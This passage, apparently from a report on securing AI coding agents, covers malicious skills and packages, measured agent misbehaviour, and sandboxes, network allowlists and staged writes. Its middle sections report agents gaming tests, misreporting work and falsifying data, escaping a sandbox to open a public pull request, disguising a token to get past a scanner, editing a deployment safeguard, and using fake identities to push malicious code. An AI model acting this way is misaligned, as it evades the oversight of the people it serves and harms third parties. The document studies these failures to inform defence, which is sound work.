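Larger surveys give higher numbers, but they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have one. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake rather than an attack. The sample may also understate the number of attacks, because marketplaces had probably removed some malicious skills before the researchers collected the rest.

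Marketplaces now scan skills, but the results are hard to interpret. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. It concludes that either many skills are malicious or the scanners raise many false alarms. The mix of publishers could also explain part of the difference. In the sample for *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), publishers had an average of 4.1 skills each on one marketplace and 1.7 on another, so a few prolific publishers can change a marketplace's rate considerably.

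False alarms are probably a large part of the explanation, because scanners seldom agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Rivera, Appel and Paz) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged were flagged by both, and all three flagged only 0.69% of the full set. Some disagreement is natural, since a scanner for known viruses and a model that reads instructions look for different problems. But a company will lose many useful skills if it rejects every one that any scanner flags, and will probably miss attacks if it waits for all three to agree.

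Scanners also miss attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) used a new detector on seven registries and flagged 620 skills. Two of its authors reviewed these by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already had security checks. The registries had not yet confirmed these findings. Even this detector was wrong about more than a third of the skills it flagged, so a person still has to read a skill before the company relies on it. This is feasible because skills are usually much shorter than software packages.

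### What each defence would have stopped

No single defence covers all four kinds of component. This table applies the common ones to the cases above:

| Defence | TanStack packages | Nx Console extension | 0DIN's repository | A skill malicious from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions with hashes | Yes, if the fixed version was older | Yes, with automatic updates off | No | No |
| A week's delay for new releases | Yes | Yes | No | Only if someone discovers it within the week |
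| An allowlist of approved tools | No, if TanStack was on it | No, if Nx Console was on it | No, if it allowed the shell | Yes, unless someone approved the skill by mistake |
| No install scripts | Probably | No | No | No |
| A container without valuable credentials | Limits the theft | Limits the theft if the editor runs there too | Limits the theft | Limits the theft |

A project can pin each package to an exact version in a lock file. The lock file can also record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. If the contents change, the hash no longer matches and the installer refuses the package. CI actions also need pinning, because the owner of an action can move a version label to different code. Nx now pins each action to a commit hash.

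Pinning protects a company from later changes to a package, but the pinned version may itself be unsafe. A lock file updated on the evening of 11 May could have pinned a poisoned TanStack release with a correct hash. Agents often update lock files as part of their work, so reviewers should treat a changed lock file as a change to the program. Pinning also delays security fixes, such as the one OpenAI's help forum lacked in July.

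Some registries also publish provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. It can expose a package built on an attacker's own computer, but Hsu notes that the malicious TanStack releases had valid provenance because the project's real release system had published them. OpenAI lists provenance checks among its improvements, but only the delay would have stopped this attack.

The delay works because security companies examine new releases quickly. The public advisory on TanStack appeared less than five hours after the first malicious release, so even a one-day delay would have been enough. Jacobs reports that the security company Wiz flagged another malicious update within minutes, but that many users had already received it automatically. A one-week delay will be less useful if attackers respond by making their code wait two weeks before it does anything.

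A delay also holds back urgent fixes. Jacobs reports that Ben Read of Wiz recommends applying security patches quickly and delaying other releases. This is sensible, but somebody must decide which releases are really security patches, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as one.

The Nx contributor was supposed to have this protection. The project's settings specified a seven-day delay, but its version of the package installer, pnpm, was too old to support the setting and ignored it without a warning. A company should therefore test the delay by trying to install a package released that day. Enforcing the delay on an internal package server is also better than setting it in a project file, which the agent may be able to edit.

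Allowlists are useful for components that developers rarely need to add, such as extensions, MCP servers and skills. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends an approved list of developer tools and, in high-security environments, no automatic updates for editor extensions. The two measures should be used together, because an update can change a tool after the company has approved it. The company cannot pin the version of a remote MCP server, so it has to rely on the server's owner or run its own copy.

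Running each MCP server in its own container keeps it away from the developer's files and other servers' credentials. The payments company could give its support-system server a key that can only read tickets, in a container that holds no other sensitive data. But the server still has to return text to the model. If a ticket contains a prompt injection, the agent may act on it using its own tools, which run outside the container.

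The container also needs its own network restrictions. According to GitHub, the firewall in its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that a company configures to prepare the agent's machine. A malicious MCP server could therefore send data to an address that the firewall would block for the agent's shell commands. The default list of permitted addresses also includes the package registries for most popular programming languages, so the firewall does not stop the agent from downloading a poisoned package.

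### Packages that don't exist

A model can also cause a supply-chain problem without reading any malicious text. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist but have plausible names. If an attacker has registered such a name on a public registry, the agent's installation command will succeed and run the attacker's code. An agent may be more exposed than a developer with an older code assistant, because it can install the package before anyone has looked at the name.

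A hash gives no protection the first time a project adds such a package, because the hash would match the attacker's file. A delay helps only while the package is new. The payments company would do better to let the agent install anything already in the lock file but require a person to approve each new dependency. That person can check who maintains the package and whether the project needs it. A fix for yen refunds probably doesn't need a new package.

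## How the model behaves when nobody attacks it

An invented package name does little harm until an attacker registers it, but many of a model's other failures do harm without an attacker. Suppose the customer's email about yen refunds is honest, the instruction file is the owner's own and every package is sound. The agent could still write a fix with a security hole, delete data by mistake, make the tests pass without fixing the bug, report checks it never ran, or change something the company never authorised it to touch.

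### Insecure code and lost data

Code can do everything the developer asked for and still be insecure. A refund search that works correctly for staff may be open to SQL injection, and a test of the refund amounts won't reveal it. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks. Each task had a secure and an insecure solution, and the models wrote insecure code in 45% of cases. Veracode chose tasks where programmers often go wrong, and the models are now old, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a current agent's pull requests are insecure. But a company still needs a separate security scan in addition to tests that check whether the code works.

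An agent can also build insecure automation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its September flagship model, describes a simulated task in which a user wanted a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests and merge pull requests that met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, including many the job didn't require, and turned off approval for individual actions.

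The card reports tests for data loss in realistic workplace software. Instructions were ambiguous and several resources looked alike, but every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9%, and Astra took none. When OpenAI added its usual instructions about when to stop and ask the user, neither model destroyed anything. The tests were deliberately tricky, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower, but a single deletion can do more harm than many bad pull requests.

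### Passing the test and reporting success

An agent asked to make a failing test pass can cheat by writing code that gives the right answer only for the test's inputs, instead of fixing the bug. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its list of posts.

OpenAI measured a more drastic kind of cheating. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it has broken into a target. It then planted a second copy of the text in a neighbouring service outside the exercise. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had turned off its cyber safeguards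 and picked nearly impossible problems, so these figures describe models under unusual pressure. Ordinary work has milder versions of that pressure, such as a ticket for a fix that can't be made in the repository the agent has.

When a model misreports its work, its other failures are harder to find. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol made false claims, such as about completed actions and checks, four times as often as Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claim to a person.

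Exaggeration is much more common than outright lying. When OpenAI had Astra redo old coding tasks from its own staff, 13.62% of the tasks drew a minor flag for misbehaviour, and OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples. A developer should therefore treat the agent's summary as a claim to check. The CI runner can confirm the agent's report that all the tests pass, but a claim that it considered every currency is hard to check automatically.

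### The pull request that OpenAI didn't want

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an agent that exceeded its authority during a task unrelated to security. The company had been making limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, it had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

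One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. Under the contest's instructions, participants submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instructions instead. Its sandbox was meant to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness and opened the pull request on the public repository. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction.

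Nobody had planted anything in the contest's instructions, which were correct for ordinary participants, but the model gave them priority over instructions from the people who had set its task. An instruction file can cause the same confusion without an attacker, for example if it tells contributors to publish their test results but the developer has told the agent to keep them private.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Several later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little harm here, but if the payments company's agent had published the fraud rules, closing the pull request would not have made them secret again.

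In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to get those solutions from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model disguised the token and tried again, and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time is not enough, since each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

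OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

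In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. The same command could have caused an outage on a machine that also ran a company's payment system.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. Its account doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. But it does show that an agent can break a clear instruction during normal technical work, even with a sandbox in place and when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

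### AISI's tests on the open internet

AISI reported a more alarming case in August 2026. From 25 to 28 July, its agents had been working on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two such ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
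|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one long attempt by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real, widely used open-source project. The agent researched the maintainers, opened a pull request, and created several fake identities to pressure one maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their coding tools to run the code. The maintainer refused the pull request, and AISI found no resulting harm.

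AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. AISI has not established whether the agent understood that the people were real.

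Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but that is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, even under the same conditions, because one bad run may have caused several others. In that run, the agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Customers could not buy these models in the configurations AISI tested, and a coding agent at a payments company has no reason to break into a network, so the incident is weak evidence about how often agents deceive people in ordinary use. It is much stronger evidence that agents can deceive people for hours without anyone suggesting it, a possibility few companies would have planned for a year earlier.

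### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then built a simulation to see whether other models would do the same. The agent faced a hard security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, on a machine where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the results of its commands, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. Sol's rate was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 completed no attacks.

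The wording of the task made a large difference. According to the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is lower than the 29.2%, probably because the two publications count different sets of runs. A company can easily do something similar by stating in each task which repositories and services the agent may use, though the two remaining failures are a reason not to rely on the wording alone.

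Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that runs agents unattended may send them a similar reply so that they don't wait all night for an answer. It would be safer for the workflow to refuse permission by default or end the session.

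The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when that suspicion is correct, the results are little evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went out of scope. An agent that reasons this way can damage real systems that it mistakes for simulated ones.

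### Staying within scope in ordinary coding work

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra respects limits better than Sol, which makes AISI's result look odd beside them:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, with the usual instructions on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% |
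| Drew a serious flag on a simulated Codex task | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Part of the explanation may be that AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Astra is far better at hacking than Sol, so it would finish more of the attacks it started. AISI's scenario also put the agent under more pressure than most of OpenAI's tests did.

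OpenAI created the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned the answers, and ran them without its outer safeguards. Most of the warnings in the second test were about low-stakes matters. Even so, 19% is high for a company that expects an agent to stop when it gets an "access denied" message.

The simulated Codex tasks come closest to a customer's situation. OpenAI took 54,218 old tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write that turn again in the normal Codex harness. A language model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor graded each new turn from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol 73, and neither reached level 4.

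The flagged tasks were ones any software company might assign, and in each case Astra was trying to do what the user wanted. When one user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Another user asked for an emergency release from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch, so Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. In a third task, an application blocked Astra from adding test users, so Astra wrote them directly into the database.

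The true rate may be higher than 0.063%, because each model wrote only one turn per task and a full session gives an agent many more chances to overreach. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and in OpenAI's tests Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, though it had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model showed such signs.

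### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Later versions don't always behave better. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

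Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Jain also said the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. This is probably the same trade-off that OpenAI met with its long-running model. Customers want an agent to keep trying when a build fails but stop when a permission check fails, and training it to persist in the first case can easily make it persist in the second.

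The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release even shortly before launch. It also shows that an organisation's good experience with one version is limited evidence about the next, since GPT-6.1 would have reached the same products under nearly the same name.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In December AISI published a test of a pre-release version on a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards, according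 to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

AISI had told the models to break in, so the test measures their ability, not whether they would stay within scope. That ability does affect how much damage an overreach could do. When Sol looked for a way around a barrier, its limited skill was an unplanned safeguard, and a company can't count on that with newer models.

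### What 300 clean sessions can tell a customer

A customer can't directly check how a hosted model will behave. It can't inspect the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Access to the weights wouldn't be enough anyway, because researchers can't yet tell from them how a model will behave. The provider can also change the model, its instructions or its safeguards without changing its name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may differ from those it published at launch, because the comparison figures may come from later versions of the same models.

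The company can run its own trial, but a trial is better at finding common failures than rare ones. Suppose the payments company runs 300 sessions, checks each one carefully and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 1% the chance is 4.9%, so the company can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. It can't rule out 0.5%, because an agent with that failure rate would pass the trial 22% of the time.

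The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean sessions. (The Wilson method, used earlier for the prompt injection tests, gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3% because it uses a two-sided interval.) To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean sessions. At ten sessions per working day, that would take more than a year, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

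The 1% limit holds only if the company notices every failure. If its reviewers would catch only half of them, 300 sessions with no detected failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Reviewers who rely on the agent's summaries will catch even fewer if the agent misreports its work. The trial tasks must also resemble the later work. Success on 300 small bug fixes is weak evidence that an agent will upgrade a database safely, and the evidence from OpenAI and AISI suggests that long or nearly impossible tasks carry the most risk.

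A trial is still worth running because it will quickly expose an agent that fails one time in 20. The company can also keep the tasks and repeat them whenever the provider announces a new version. The trial should include some tasks that the agent can't complete without exceeding its permissions, to check whether the agent stops and reports that it can't finish.

### Whether rare is rare enough

Serious failures appear to be rare when the normal safeguards are on. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Anthropic's models reached real systems in four security tests, which ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but they did. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.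 OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the July intrusion at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). All three organisations were judging their own tests or products, but their findings agree with the low rate in the simulated Codex tasks.

A low rate per session can still produce regular failures. If the 0.063% rate held at the payments company, its 2,500 sessions a year would lead to about 1.6 serious failures, with a 79% chance of at least one. A large company with 50,000 sessions a year could expect about 31. These figures are rough because OpenAI's staff and tasks differ from other companies', but the large company could expect a year without a failure only if the true rate were many times lower.

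Both readings fit the evidence, and they matter for different decisions. The low rate supports using an agent for work where a failure is easy to reverse, such as a change on an unmerged branch. It is a poor reason to give the same agent a production database key, because the rate doesn't measure how much damage one failure would do. The company can do little about how often the model overreaches, but it can do much more to limit what the agent can access.

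## Sandboxes, network limits and staged writes

A company can use ordinary software to limit what an agent does, and those limits work the same way whether the model is behaving well, following an attacker's instructions or pursuing its task too eagerly. GitHub describes an agent as dangerous when it has private data, untrusted content and outbound access together, a combination that security researchers call the lethal trifecta. The payments company's agent has all three, since it reads private code and a customer's email and can reach GitHub and the internet. The agent needs the code to do its job, and the company can't keep untrusted content out of every task, so most of the limits will have to apply to what the agent can send out or change.

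### Isolating files and processes

A sandbox relies on the operating system to enforce a policy. When a command tries to open a file that the policy doesn't allow, the system refuses, whatever the model's reason for running the command. A virtual machine is a stronger sandbox than a container. A container shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let the agent out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes control of it still has to break through the layer that separates virtual machines.

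GitHub (2026) made a local sandbox for Copilot generally available on 7 October. On a developer's own computer, it restricts the files, network addresses and credentials that Copilot's commands can use, including the login for GitHub's command-line tool. The malware that infected the Nx contributor's computer stole this kind of login token. The sandbox can stop a package that the agent installs from accessing such a token, but it doesn't help if the developer installs the same package in another window, because it restricts only what Copilot starts.

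GitHub (2026) described the sandbox's defaults in the Copilot app in an announcement two weeks earlier. If the operating system can't enforce the sandbox policy, the command fails with an error. This is the right choice, given that the Nx contributor's package installer silently ignored a security setting it didn't support. But the sandbox is off until the developer turns it on for a project, so a company that wants to rely on it should require it through the central settings, which developers can't weaken.

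Even a perfect sandbox has to let the agent write to the project, or the agent couldn't fix anything. The developer and the CI runner later run that project outside the sandbox. If the agent has put harmful code in a test, that code runs with the developer's full access to her computer when she runs the test.

### Network allowlists

A network allowlist names the addresses that the agent may contact. The agent's traffic typically goes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to listed addresses and refuses the rest. For its Copilot cloud agent, GitHub lets an administrator list either a domain, which also covers all its subdomains, or a URL, which covers only that host and the paths below the one given. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot reports the address and the command in the pull request, so the reviewer can see what the agent tried to reach. Repository administrators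 can add their own entries unless the organisation turns this off, so the agent may be able to contact addresses that aren't on the organisation's list.

An allowlist controls where data goes, but data can still leak through an allowed address if the attacker can read something there. Package registries accept uploads from anyone with an account, and a code host has public issues and comments. Novee's researchers got data out using only the download counts on Hugging Face, and the Comment and Control attack got data out through GitHub. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

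The payments company could make its allowlist much shorter than the default by turning off the recommended list, which includes the public package registries, and allowing only the URL of its own package server. The agent's shell commands could then install packages only from that server, which can enforce the delay on new releases. GitHub would remain reachable, but if the agent's token can write only to one private repository, most of what the agent writes there will be visible only to colleagues. An attacker could get around this by putting his own GitHub token in the planted text, since the allowlist checks only the address.

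### Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment

An agent can't leak a key that it can't read. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, the feature that GitLost targeted, to give the agent no access to secrets, according to its account of the design. The agent's requests to the company that runs the model need a key, which is kept in a separate container. A proxy there adds the key to the requests and forwards them. Another container, the MCP gateway, keeps the credentials for MCP servers away from the agent in the same way.

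This prevents theft of the key but not all misuse of it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to verify the identity of code already running in the agent's container. A malicious package there could therefore send its own requests to the model at the company's expense without seeing the key. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports a default spending cap of $10 per run, which should keep the damage modest.

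An agent also needs compilers, scripts and settings from the machine it runs on, which makes it hard to hide every secret there. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This avoids reinstalling the tools, but it works only if GitHub covers the right folders. The documentation also describes a mode in which the agent can read and write the runner's home folder, so it could read a key that a setup step left there.

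The best way to protect a secret is not to store one. Agentic workflows used to need a stored personal access token, but GitHub announced in June 2026 that they can use the runner's short-lived token instead (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*).

None of these measures protects a password in an old version of a source file, because the agent can read the repository. For the payments company, the fraud rules may be more sensitive than any password.

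### Copilot cloud agent, from task to pull request

Copilot cloud agent runs on a machine in GitHub's cloud and has permission to push code. GitHub limits it at each stage of a task:

1. Only someone with write access to the repository can start the agent. GitHub never shows it comments from people without write access, and removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from what it does show.
2. The agent works behind the firewall.
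3. It can push to only one branch. For a new task GitHub creates a branch whose name begins with `copilot/`. If someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. It can't run Git's push command itself, and the repository's branch rules still apply.
4. Before finishing, GitHub's tools scan the new code for security flaws and secrets and check new packages against a database of known problems. Copilot's code review gives a second opinion. The agent tries to fix what they find.
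5. The agent opens a draft pull request. It can't mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it.
6. By default, CI workflows wait until someone with write access clicks an approval button.

Restricting the agent to a single branch is probably the most valuable of these limits, because it makes most mistakes easy to undo. If the agent deletes the refund code, the deletion stays on an unmerged branch. This protection is weaker when the agent works on an existing pull request, because it can change a colleague's unfinished work.

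The limits on who can start the agent don't help with the yen refunds. The support worker has write access, and the customer's email is visible in the issue she created. The package check would also have missed the poisoned TanStack releases in the first few hours, before the public advisory appeared.

Anyone can read a draft pull request in a public repository as soon as it opens, so an agent that puts private information in one has disclosed it, even if the draft is later closed. The approval button in step 6 protects the runner's secrets only if the person who clicks it has read the code.

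Companies can also set up automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to events in the repository. By default, automations ignore events from people without write access. The company chooses which tools each automation can use, and if it opts in to events from outsiders, it should choose those tools as if an outsider were going to use them.

### Three layers of trust in GitHub Agentic Workflows

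GitHub Agentic Workflows became generally available on 28 October 2026. The author of a workflow describes the job in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns this into an ordinary CI workflow with fixed limits. Copilot, Claude or Codex can do the work. GitHub's design assumes that an attacker may take complete control of the agent's container, and it divides the protection into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | What it depends on | What breaks if it fails |
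|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation (GitHub's "substrate") | Keeps the agent, the MCP servers and the containers that hold keys apart | The hardware, the kernel, the container software, the firewall, the API proxy and the MCP gateway | The agent may reach other components' keys, and the guarantees of the other two layers may no longer hold |
| Configuration | Determines which components run, which tokens they get and what they can contact | The workflow's author, the compiler and whoever issued the tokens | A properly isolated component has more access than it should |
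| Plan | Divides the job into stages and checks what passes from one to the next | The compiler and the definition of each stage | A harmful change can get past the checks and reach GitHub |

The layers cover different failures. Isolation can keep an agent away from a token in another container, but it doesn't protect a token that the configuration gives the agent. The plan can hold back a pull request until something has checked it, but it can't contain an agent that has escaped its container.

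Rojas reports that the October release can also run agents in small virtual machines, which strengthens isolation. In strict mode, the compiler blocks write permissions for the agent's job and requires the author to specify network access. It can't determine whether the agent needs to read a particular repository, so the author still has to decide that.

The protection also applies only to writes that use the intended route. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protection doesn't cover workflows that grant write permission directly, or custom jobs that an author adds. Both can be reasonable, but a company that uses them can't assume the standard checks have run.

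### One pull request on the staged-write path

A staged write is a change that the agent requests but a separate component, which holds the write permission, checks and carries out. GitHub calls its version "safe outputs". Suppose the payments company uses it for the yen refunds, with Claude as the agent. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and its other documentation describe a path like this:

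1. *Compilation.* An engineer writes the workflow and allows one pull request per run. The compiler checks the settings and pins each outside CI action to a commit hash.
2. *Input.* The support worker assigns the issue. GitHub cleans up its text by disabling HTML tags, removing control characters and blanking out links to unlisted sites. An instruction in plain English passes through unchanged.
3. *Work.* The agent reads the code with a read-only token and edits its own copy. When it asks for a pull request, a small server checks the format of the request and adds it to a file. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
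4. *Transfer.* The agent's job ends. The runner stores the request and the patch (the list of edits) as files for the next job to download. The agent's job never has the write token.
5. *Detection.* A separate job, also without write permission, has an AI model look for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. If it finds a threat, or fails to finish, the workflow stops.
6. *Checks.* A job with write permission checks the format again, counts the requests, cleans the text, checks any links and confirms the target repository. It also refuses patches that touch protected files.
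7. *Writing.* The same job opens a draft pull request on a new branch. By default, this doesn't start any tests on the CI runner.

The checks in step 6 are ordinary code and give the same result every time for the same input. If the agent has permission to create three new issues and asks for four, the specification requires the job to reject all four. Even if an attacker controls the agent, persuasive text in the issue can't change that rule.

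The protected files listed in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* include package manifests and lock files for many languages, everything in the CI workflow folder, and the agent's instruction files. Protecting them closes several routes by which one pull request could affect later sessions or the runner. An author can also limit the agent to a list of files it may change, which would suit an agent that updates documentation.

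The published list has no entries for Rust or PHP package manifests. The instruction files it protects also depend on which agent is running, so a workflow that uses Claude protects CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md, which Codex reads. If a company uses both agents, one could open a pull request that changes the other's instructions. Test files aren't on the list either, and shouldn't be, because fixing a bug properly usually means adding a test, but this means malicious code can still get in through one.

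Holding back the CI tests protects the runner's secrets, but the reviewer first sees the change without test results. GitHub lets the author supply an extra token that starts the tests automatically. The company should allow this only if the test job holds no valuable secrets.

The staged path can't show that a change is correct. A patch that rounds yen refunds the wrong way can still have the correct format, touch only permitted files and contain no secrets. According to the specification, an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

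### Detection by the same model

According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent unless the author chooses another. It has a different prompt, which tells it to look for threats, and it sees the agent's output and patch but not its live session. This separation is useful because a model that has followed a misleading issue for an hour may recognise the problem when it reviews the result in a fresh session with only one question to answer.

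But the attacker may have influenced what the detector reads. If a planted instruction led the agent to copy text into the patch, that text can also contain instructions for the detector. A model that missed a flaw when writing the code may also miss it when reviewing. The agent and the detector are therefore likely to fail together more often than two unrelated checks would. GitHub's page gives no figures for how many attacks the detector catches or how many harmless changes it blocks.

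The author can use a different engine and add conventional scanners for secrets and insecure code. The payments company should probably do both, because a secret scanner doesn't follow instructions in the text it scans. The author can also turn detection off, and may be tempted to if false alarms keep blocking useful work.

### A misconfigured token

In the GitLost attack, an agent posted a private file in a public comment without breaking any of these layers. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* says a workflow needs explicit authentication to read a repository other than its own, so somebody must have supplied a token with broader access.

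With that token in place, isolation could work perfectly and still not prevent the leak. The agent didn't have to escape from its container or steal a key, because the configuration had given it access. A check on the type or number of writes would have allowed the comment, since the agent had permission to post comments. A filter for passwords would have found none in an ordinary README. The AI detector might have flagged the text, but only if it identified it as private.

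*Security Architecture* states that the plan layer doesn't protect against mistakes in assigning permissions, whether in issuing the token or in configuring the workflow. The attack also shows why "read-only" is a misleading description of a safe agent. The agent changed nothing in the private repository, and it caused all the harm by reading that repository and then writing an apparently harmless comment somewhere else.

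### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI use similar limits but put them in different places. When Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025, it let shell commands write to the project folder and sent their network traffic through a proxy that allowed only approved domains. The commands could still read most of the computer's files by default, so developers who wanted to hide their keys had to block the folders that held them.

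Anthropic's hosted version, Claude Code on the web, keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The agent has a limited credential for a proxy, which checks each Git operation, including whether the agent is pushing to the right branch, before adding the token. This is similar to how Copilot limits its agent to a single branch. However, the proxy forwards a permitted push immediately, whereas GitHub Agentic Workflows holds the change until the agent has finished and other jobs have checked it.

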